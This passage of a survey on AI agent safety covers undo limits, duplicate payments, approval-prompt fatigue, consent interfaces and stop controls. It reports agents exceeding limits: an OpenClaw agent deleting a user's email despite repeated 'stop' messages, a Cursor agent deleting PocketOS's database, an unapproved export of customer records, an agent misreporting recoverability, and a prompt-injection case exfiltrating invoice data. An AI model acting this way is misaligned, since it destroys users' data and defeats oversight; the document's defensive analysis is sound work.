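*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that each compensation needs its own permission and can fail. If each works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four compensations for the trip succeed only 81 percent of the time. If any fail, the agent has to tell the user which ones, because a partly restored trip can be worse than a cancelled one.

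A traditional saga has a fixed list of steps, so programmers can write the compensations in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it has to find the right compensation and the details needed to carry it out. To rebook the hotel, for example, it needs the dates, the room type and the old price, which may disappear from the site after the cancellation.

*CoAgent* (2026) handles this by building each tool in three parts. The first saves the information needed to reverse the action, the second carries out the action, and the third reverses it. Before deleting a database, for instance, the tool saves a copy of its structure and contents. For the hotel, it would save the booking details before cancelling, though it couldn't guarantee that a room would still be available.

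Few systems offer anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and describes rollback as the rarest capability. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design that current production systems are furthest from supporting.

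A harness could also refuse any action it can't reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task area, and the largest gains went to weaker models on airline tasks. The strongest model did worse in all three areas. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, but some loss is to be expected, because users often want things that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email.

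### How a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose an agent transfers money and then goes back to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The bank still has the payment, but the agent's context no longer contains it. *ACRFence* (2026) describes what can happen next:

1. The agent generates a reference number and sends the transfer, which the bank carries out.
2. A crash or an undo returns the agent to the earlier checkpoint.
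3. The agent sees an unfinished task and tries the transfer again.
4. The model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts the request as a second payment.

Ordinary software avoids this by resending the original request with the same number, so the bank can tell it is a repeat. A model writes the request again from scratch, and even a small change can stop the bank from recognising the duplicate. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once.

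The same thing can happen without a checkpoint if the bank's reply gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost replies in 12 workflows, including a subscription renewal and a wire transfer. When the harness simply retried after the error, it duplicated an outside effect in 53 percent of all trials, and in every trial of the five workflows that had no protection against duplicates.

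Attaching a fixed identifier to each request eliminated duplicates in the three workflows where the service checked it. Across all 12 workflows, the duplicate rate fell only to 45 percent because most of the services ignored the identifier. The main tests used two small models, but a better model doesn't solve the problem if it can't check whether the first payment went through.

The harness should therefore create the identifier itself, store it outside the checkpoint and reuse it for every retry. It should also ask the bank whether the payment exists before trying again. If the bank can't confirm either way, the agent should stop and tell the user. The list of payments already made must survive an undo, so "restore everything" must not include it.

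In the cancelled-trip example, a restored agent might email the colleague again. It might also look for a booking to cancel, find the March one gone, and cancel the summer one instead.

### What existing undo features restore

According to *ACRFence*, Claude Code, Cursor, LangGraph and Google's ADK let someone return an agent to an earlier checkpoint. Users may also have other ways to recover their work, each covering something different.

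| Feature | What it can restore | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checkpoint | Saved local state of the agent's work | Payments, messages and changes in other services |
| Git | Saved versions of the files it tracks | Unsaved work, ignored files and files outside the project |
| Trash | Files that a program moved there | Files that a command deleted directly |
| iCloud's recovery feature | Files deleted in the past 30 days | Files that were never in iCloud |
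| Gmail's Undo Send | A message still within its short delay | A delivered message |

Reopening a closed browser tab is even less predictable. Waghmare and Sufi found that one browser recovered text typed in a plain box but lost text typed in a richer editor. An agent that closes a tab with a half-written form may therefore destroy what was written.

Agents' statements about recovery are also unreliable. The Register reports that after Replit's agent deleted the SaaStr database, Replit said it couldn't restore the data, but the customer recovered it with a rollback. The harness should check which backups exist before telling a user that something is gone.

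An undo button also needs a label that shows what it can't reverse before the user relies on it. For the trip, the label could read "Restore 14 files and the calendar entry. The hotel booking stays cancelled, and your colleague keeps the email." A label with only "Undo" would suggest that pressing the button restores the hotel booking too.

### Why 0.8 percent can still matter

If irreversible actions are rare, undo can cover nearly everything an agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated that only 0.8 percent of tool calls appeared irreversible. For the estimate, Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's API.

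That is still about 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample. If they were spread evenly, a run of 50 calls would have a 33 percent chance of containing at least one, and a run of 200 calls would have an 80 percent chance. In practice they cluster, so many coding runs would contain none, while a run that answers customers' emails would contain many.

Irreversible mistakes also waste more time. The earlier figures were 300 minutes for a permanent deletion and half a minute for a move to the trash. If those figures are typical of irreversible and reversible mistakes, and the agent is equally likely to get any call wrong, the irreversible 0.8 percent of calls would cause 83 percent of the lost time.

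The estimate also depends heavily on what agents do today. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic notes that work with many repeated file edits is overrepresented. Claude judged each call separately and couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

In Waghmare and Sufi's collection, by contrast, 115 of the 203 tools that can change something (57 percent) fell into the most severe class. They counted available tools, not how often agents use them, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's estimate. But it suggests that the share Anthropic estimated will rise as agents take on more work outside programming.

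They also replayed 1,209 harmless runs from two benchmarks that included customer-service tasks. A harness that asked before any action that it couldn't exactly reverse or that might leak data would have interrupted 22 percent of the calls. Asking before every change would have produced almost the same number of prompts, so reversibility may not prevent many interruptions for agents that handle bookings and accounts.

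For coding agents, the low figure supports a combined approach. An agent that makes 200 calls would need approval for fewer than two of them on average, so the user could consider each request carefully. This works only if the harness recognises the irreversible calls, which is why Waghmare and Sufi treat every unknown call as irreversible.

### Delaying an action to make it reversible

If the harness holds outgoing emails in a queue, cancelling one before it is sent restores the earlier state exactly, because nobody outside has seen it. When several agents work at once, *CoAgent* similarly blocks emails and payments until the agents earlier in the order have made their work final, so an agent can't announce a result that another is about to reverse.

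The delay has to match how long users take to look. Suppose they check on the agent after $m$ minutes on average and are equally likely to do so at any moment. The chance that they look within a delay of $t$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-t/m}$$

If users take ten minutes on average to see the email, they have a 5 percent chance of seeing it in time to stop it with Gmail's longest send delay, which is 30 seconds. With a one-hour delay, the chance rises to more than 99 percent.

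If the user does nothing, an email awaiting approval stays unsent, but a delayed email eventually goes out. For an overnight run, starting the countdown when the user returns and sees the queue would be safer. Pressing "Stop" should also freeze the queue, or the agent's last messages could go out after the user thinks the agent has stopped.

The harness can't hold some actions for long. If the hotel's free cancellation ends at six o'clock, holding the request until seven costs the user €85. The harness should show that deadline beside the queued cancellation and ask the user before six whether to send it. It can hold the email to the colleague until the hotel has confirmed the cancellation and the user has had time to read the message.

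## Whether people catch a dangerous action when asked

All five approaches leave some decisions to a person. Even an agent built around undo has to ask before it pays for something. The protection this gives depends on how often people refuse bad requests, and experiments have found refusal rates from 14 to 76 percent. Supporters of approval prompts and supporters of an automated reviewer disagree mainly about which of these rates is closest to ordinary use.

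### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

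Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, and the rest of this table can be calculated from those figures.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
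| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the reviewer and a tester to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked and about 5 percent of those it missed. A product that refers only a few doubtful actions to the user might do better, because the user would see far fewer prompts.

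Detection also fell during the sessions. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 percent after answering 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed level. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, most of them harmless.

Fatigue during the session can't be the main cause, though, because about 83 percent of the testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may already have had a habit of clicking "Allow", or they may have been concentrating on the coding task. Part of the drop to 5 percent may also be because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers.

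### How far the result carries

Showing each tester only one dangerous command avoided the suspicion that a second might have raised, and the 1,053 separate answers give a margin of error of only about two percentage points. But because each person made only one decision, the 13.6 percent average can't show whether a few careful testers would have caught nearly every dangerous command or everyone would have caught one occasionally.

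The commands were also clearly dangerous, which many harmful commands aren't. Zhong and colleagues cite `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a program that also steals the user's data. A person asked to approve that command would have little reason to refuse, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it either.

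The test environment probably made people less careful. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they owned. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the study wouldn't let them do real damage. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the prompt, but may also have answered thousands of prompts before and grown less attentive.

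The swap may have helped the reviewer too. Since the experimenters replaced only the text of the prompt, the dangerous command probably had little to do with the tester's request. A reviewer that compares actions with requests should easily detect such a mismatch. In real use, this reviewer's known misses were mostly cases where it wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias. But the announcement doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

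These weaknesses could change both figures considerably, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. People who answer prompts while doing something else seem to miss most dangerous commands, though how many they miss on their own computers is still unknown.

### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in real use. The company says a rate this high suggests many people click reflexively, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

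The approval rate can't show how many dangerous requests people catch. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and users refuse 30. Those 30 refusals could include all 10 dangerous requests or none. Counting the catches requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as in the experiment with the swapped prompt.

The testers refused the dangerous command more than four times as often as Claude Code users refuse an ordinary prompt. The two groups differ, but the higher refusal rate suggests that at least some testers were reading the prompts.

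In March, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent, so the share of refusals more than halved in about five months. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The drop could also have come from changes in who still used manual approval.

### Approval fatigue in everyday work

Code review provides evidence over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers of code changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects during 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

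The changes didn't get smaller over time, so the later ones weren't obviously easier to review. Reviewers in these projects hadn't become more lenient in general either, since approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. Among the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving and 28 percent became less so. The study is good evidence that people's behaviour changes with experience, but weaker evidence that they become careless.

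Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a product that learns from approvals shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. Yan suggests that a product offer a narrow standing rule after the user has approved several similar actions, but if the user approved them without reading, the rule would keep allowing actions the user may not want. Before offering a rule, the product could show the user what the earlier actions did and ask whether they wanted all of them.

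The problem is older than AI agents. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look familiar. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions that Android phones listed when they installed an app (recounted in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that how well browser warnings work depends strongly on their design.

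### Careful reviewers who approve actions quickly

Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still often approve some kinds of action without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent (64 of 105) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67 percent (65 of 97), and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

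Developers can review code whenever they have time, but they have to decide whether to allow an agent's action in the middle of other work. The action's effects may also never appear in the code. For example, an agent could read a password file and still produce a good program, and a developer who reviewed only the program wouldn't find out.

The headline figure may overstate how careless developers are, because it counts anyone who was lax about at least one of seven kinds of action. The most common was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36 percent often approved without a close look. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, the share was 21 percent. Quickly approving a familiar web request can be sensible. The results also depend on people's memory and honesty, and the survey didn't cover standing rules that let actions through without a prompt.

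Among developers aware of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. More warnings about the dangers of AI agents therefore seem unlikely to help much.

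Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. They may simply be more careful people, but Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives them something concrete to check. An approval prompt could do the same.

### Stronger warnings still miss most problems

A product could also try to hold people's attention with stronger warnings. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks to do, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Each person got one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

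| Warning | Noticed or suspected a problem |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when an answer looked suspicious | 25.0% |

The interrupting alert worked best, but three-quarters of the people who got it still noticed nothing unusual. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants with each of the three warnings. People in this study had to notice faults in an agent's answers, which differs from refusing a specific action. Still, the results suggest that a more prominent warning isn't enough if people can't see what is wrong.

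### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people do better when the prompt contains the evidence they need. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

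Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. The user can recognise the problem only by connecting the file's contents with an earlier step and the original instruction. Binding the approval to the exact action wouldn't help, since that action itself breaks the user's rule.

Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four design principles:

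1. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word, so the user doesn't have to remember it.
2. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's description.
3. It combines the earlier steps and the pending action into one statement of the consequence. In the example, it states that the attachment contains raw invoice data and that approving the request would send it to the auditor.
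4. It links each claim to the recorded events behind it and marks any missing evidence.

The ledger doesn't tell the user whether the action breaks the restriction. The user still has to compare the two.

The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 assigned to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests, six safe and six unsafe, making 960 decisions in all. The first interface showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's restriction and a complete chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, showed the same facts as the third but organised them by consequence.

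| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger. But with the ledger, people took about twice as long as with the short description, refused more safe requests and reported a heavier mental workload.

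Organising the facts in a ledger may not have reduced unsafe approvals compared with the log. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There is somewhat better evidence that the ledger saved time, about five seconds per decision. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

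### What these rates would mean for 1,000 requests

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use. The next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe. It uses the median decision time as the average, so a few very slow decisions would make the total hours higher than shown.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved, out of 10 | Safe requests refused, out of 990 | Time for all 1,000 |
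|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 5.5 | 83 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact details | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 hours |
| Restriction and full log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Consent Ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours |

With the ledger, users stop about three more unsafe actions than with the short description, but they also wrongly refuse 58 more safe ones and spend an extra 4.7 hours. That is about 19 needless refusals and an hour and a half for each additional unsafe action stopped. The extra refusals and time are justified if the action would have deleted a company's database, but not if it would only have moved a calendar entry.

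With either interface, only about one refusal in 20 would stop an unsafe action. The others would block harmless actions, so the agent would have to find another way to do them and might prompt the user again.

People probably wouldn't keep refusing safe requests at this rate. Even the short description implies about 87 refusals in 1,000 requests, nearly three times the 30 that Claude Code users make. People are likely to refuse fewer requests, both safe and unsafe, when unsafe ones are rare, so the table probably overstates needless refusals and understates unsafe approvals. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk under such conditions and recommend experiments that vary the share of unsafe requests.

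They also tested the software behind the ledger without any people. It tracks which files and data each new file came from, and it can block an action that appears to break the user's restriction. With two small models, this reduced attacks that caused harm from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 runs each. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks. This suggests that software could block the clear violations, so that people see only requests where the evidence is incomplete or the restriction is open to interpretation. But the software needs a complete record. When part of the record was missing and the software blocked every uncertain action, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7 percent.

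### Feeling sure without having checked enough

Better evidence can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge whether an agent's finished answers were correct. People judged 77 percent correctly with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 73 percent with the original display, but 12 participants are too few to draw much from that difference. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original.

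This may be partly because the new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even when the record was wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and looked at the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. So a user who feels sure about a request may have checked the wrong thing.

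People's confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the Consent Ledger than with the other three interfaces. But every consequence it showed in the experiment was correct. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong statement presented confidently could mislead people, and they propose testing that next. Until someone does, a prompt that states a consequence should also let the user open the file or message it describes.

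### Why approval did well in Yan's experiment

In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve each action blocked 60 percent of the overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Several differences could explain the gap.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One in the whole session | 7 of 18 |
| Main task | Coding | Supervising the agent |
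| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description, including the data, recipient or amount |
| Length | In some sessions, 50 or more prompts before the dangerous one | 18 prompts, in a study of about 11 minutes |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 60% |

Yan's participants had good reason to pay attention. More than a third of the requests went beyond the task, so they would have seen one early and expected more. They also had no other work to finish, whereas an Anthropic tester who stopped to study each command would have made slower progress on the coding.

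Yan's requests were also easier to understand. Anyone can decide whether they want an agent to read their private messages, but judging whether a shell command is dangerous takes technical knowledge and sometimes a look at files that the prompt doesn't show. Yan's participants spent an average of about eight seconds on each action, less than the volunteers in the ledger experiment spent on even the shortest prompts, so people can evidently make good decisions quickly if the request is clear.

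The two experiments also measured somewhat different things. Some of the overreach in Yan's experiment was a matter of taste, whereas Anthropic used commands that nobody should have wanted. But this difference can't explain the whole gap, because 65 percent of the people asked to approve actions by hand also refused the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so the results don't show which mattered most. A coding agent that asks for approval dozens of times a day is much more like Anthropic's experiment than Yan's. Results for an agent that asks twice a week, in plain language, whether it may send money could well be closer to Yan's.

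### Adding detection to the rule for when to ask

These experiments supply figures for the rule for when to ask. Let $d$ be the chance that the user refuses an unwanted action when asked, which the earlier version called $q$. With $p$ the chance that the action is unwanted, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead and $c$ the cost of the prompt, asking is worthwhile when

$$d \times p \times L > c$$

For the hotel cancellation, $p$ was 2 percent, $L$ was 60 minutes and $c$ was a quarter of a minute. At the testers' detection rate, the left side becomes

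$$0.136 \times 0.02 \times 60 \approx 0.16 \text{ minutes}$$

This is less than the 15 seconds the prompt takes, so asking no longer saves time overall. Over 100 such cancellations, the prompts would take 25 minutes and save only about 16. Even the 17 percent detection rate from early in the testers' sessions would be too low for the prompts to save more time than they take.

The next table does the same for the three actions in the cancelled trip that seemed worth a prompt. The last column uses the ledger's detection rate of 75.8 percent.

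| Action | Expected loss without a prompt | Loss prevented at 13.6% detection | Loss prevented at 75.8% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the hotel booking | 1.2 minutes | 0.16 minutes | 0.91 minutes |
| Email the colleague | 1.5 minutes | 0.20 minutes | 1.14 minutes |
| Delete the folder permanently | 120 minutes | 16 minutes | 91 minutes |

At the lower rate, only the permanent deletion justifies a 15-second prompt. With the ledger, all three justify a prompt, even though each decision takes about 33 seconds.

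The result for the hotel depends on how long the prompt takes, though. People who click "Allow" without reading may lose only two or three seconds. That is below the break-even point of about ten seconds, so the rule would favour asking again. But such a prompt would leave 86 percent of the expected loss in place and give the user and the company the false impression that someone had checked the action.

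The rule can also help choose between prompts. Users take about 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the short description, and they catch about 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. Ignoring needless refusals, the extra time is worthwhile if the expected loss is more than about 0.9 minutes. If each needless refusal takes two minutes of the user's time, the threshold rises to about 1.3 minutes, just above the expected loss for the hotel booking. A product could therefore use a short prompt for a small purchase and reserve the full evidence for an action like the permanent deletion.

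Answering one agent's prompt can also delay other tasks waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one person's attention. It recommends assigning each question a penalty for the attention it uses and letting agents withdraw questions they have since resolved themselves.

Developers can't apply the rule well without estimating $d$ for their own users. They could do this as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing users a dangerous request that does nothing if approved, then telling them it was a test. Users would need to agree to this beforehand, and some would find it irritating. But the tests would make dangerous-looking requests less rare, which might keep people more alert to the real ones.

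## Whether a person can stop an agent in time

A user who approved a bad action, or was never asked to approve it, may still notice it while the agent is working. Stopping the agent helps only if the user sees the problem and reaches a control, and the control takes effect before the agent has finished. In one 2026 incident, an AI safety researcher saw her agent deleting her email but couldn't make it stop. In another that year, a coding agent deleted a company's database faster than anyone could have reacted.

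### Pause, stop, takeover and revoking access

Users can halt an agent in four ways, which differ in what keeps running afterwards:

- A pause holds the agent's next tool call and keeps the task, so the user can resume it.
- A stop ends the run.
- In a takeover, the agent waits while the user works in its browser or files, and continues if the user hands control back.
- Revoking access withdraws the agent's credentials, so the connected service refuses its calls.

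Products vary, but the effects are typically these:

| | Action in progress | Queued actions | Sub-agents | Scheduled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Usually finishes | Wait | May carry on unless the pause covers them | Start at their usual time |
| Stop | A local command may end partway. Nobody can recall a request that another service has received. | The harness should discard them | May carry on until the user stops them separately | Start at their usual time |
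| Takeover | Finishes or ends before the user gets control | Wait, but may no longer fit what the user has changed | May carry on elsewhere | Start at their usual time, perhaps in the account the user is working in |
| Revoking access | Finishes if the service has already accepted it | Fail when they reach that service | Fail if they use the same credentials | Start, but can't use that account |

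In Claude Code, pressing Esc interrupts the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. To end sub-agents running in the background, the user has to press a different key combination twice within three seconds. Someone who knows only about Esc could easily think that it had stopped the sub-agents too.

The `/stop` command does different things in different agents. In OpenClaw, it ends the current agent session, while a separate command shuts down the program that runs the agents. People often confuse the two, according to All Things How. In Hermes, `/stop` kills all running background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*.

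Closing the app may only postpone a scheduled task. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude Cowork skips a task if the app is closed at the scheduled time, then runs it when the user reopens the app. OpenClaw's *Release notes v2026.9.2* (2026) announce that some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This helps after a power cut, but a user may restart the computer to end a runaway task. The harness therefore has to record that the user stopped the task on purpose.

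Revoking access works even if the harness is faulty, because the connected service rejects the agent's requests. It does not help if the product keeps using the old permission, as reopened Cowork sessions did with folders.

### Why a typed "stop" may not stop anything

Many users will type "stop" into the chat when an agent misbehaves. This will often work, but in the basic agent loop the harness only adds the message to the prompt, and the model can still respond with another tool call.

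The message may also reach the model too late. aksika's *Mid-Run Steering*, the documentation of a small agent project, explains that a `/wait` message reaches the model only after the current tool call has finished. If that call runs a script that works through a whole inbox, the script could delete the last email before the message arrives.

A stop in the harness ends the agent's loop. The harness stops prompting the model and running its tool calls, so any further text from the model has no effect. This works even if the model has misread the request or is following malicious instructions from a web page.

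A chat box can hide this difference, because some harnesses check messages for stop words before the model receives them. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists 20 English phrases that abort a run when sent as the whole message. By default, other messages sent during a run only steer the agent at the model's next turn. A user who types "stop, that's the wrong inbox" therefore probably won't end the run, although "stop" alone would.

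OpenClaw's documentation also tells users to ask the agent to kill any background processes it has started. Stopping them then depends on the model, which is the wrong arrangement if the model is malfunctioning.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to make room. Yue says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

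The agent began deleting Yue's mail. In the screenshot Willison describes, she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran "like I was defusing a bomb" to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the process there.

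OpenClaw apparently already had a working stop command. PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* (2026) quotes a reply to Yue saying that "stop" would have aborted the run, and notes that her screenshots never show her sending that word by itself. OpenClaw (2026) soon added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to its list of stop phrases in version 2026.2.24. The current list also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's commands would now end the run. The fix is useful, but a user watching their email disappear shouldn't have to guess which words the harness recognises.

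It isn't clear how much mail Yue lost. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. One command in the screenshot refers to putting mail in the trash, so some of it may have been recoverable. The accounts are all based on Yue's own posts and screenshots.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

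The Cursor agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent was doing a routine task when it found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting service Railway.

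Crane, a company founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent deleted the company's production database with a single request, which took nine seconds. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company eventually recovered the data, but advises some caution because part of the story comes from the agent's own explanation.

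If a user looks at the agent every ten minutes on average, the chance that they look within a given nine seconds is 1.5 percent, by the formula for delayed emails. For someone who looks once a minute, the chance is 14 percent. Even that person would probably have been too late, because Railway had already received the request.

Wang and colleagues put the two incidents in separate categories because the users had different options. Yue saw the problem and had several minutes to act, so a working stop would probably have saved some of her mail. At PocketOS, even a perfect stop button would not have helped. The company needed a safeguard before the deletion, such as an approval prompt or a delay.

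An Australian telecommunications firm's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records without an approval step, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

For an agent that repeats a harmful action, the damage depends on its speed and on how long the stop takes. If it performs $r$ harmful actions per second, the number it completes is

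$$N = r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

How much an agent does before it stops depends on how long the user takes to notice the problem, how long they take to reach a control, and how long the control takes to work. In an invented example, an agent deletes one email per second. The user notices after 60 seconds and presses "Stop" on their phone ten seconds later. The harness ends the run two seconds after that, by which time the agent has deleted 72 emails. If the phone's button doesn't work and the user needs another three minutes to get to their computer, the loss rises to 252.

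The formula doesn't help with a case like PocketOS, where one action did all the damage.

### How often Claude Code users interrupt

According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, Claude Code users with about ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Use of full automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20 percent of sessions among new users to over 40 percent among users with 750 or more sessions.

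These figures may mean that experienced users monitor the agent more actively. They let it work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. New users have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action at the prompt.

They may also mean that experienced users check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that these users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They interrupted about 9 percent of turns, and an interruption rate can't show whether anyone was watching the rest.

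Suppose 100 turns each contain five actions that need approval. If the share of turns with automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 percent, users answer 300 prompts instead of 400 and interrupt the agent nine times instead of five. Whether the four extra interruptions make up for the 100 fewer prompts depends on how carefully users were answering. If they caught as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did, they lost little protection by answering fewer prompts.

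Each reading is probably true of some users. The experienced group may also do different work, and people who kept using the product for 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could mean the agent needed less help or staff paid less attention.

An interruption also isn't necessarily a successful stop. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often users interrupt, how many steps they take compared with the agent, and whether they hand control back. The last two measures would distinguish a quick correction from a run that the user gave up on, while an interruption rate counts both the same way.

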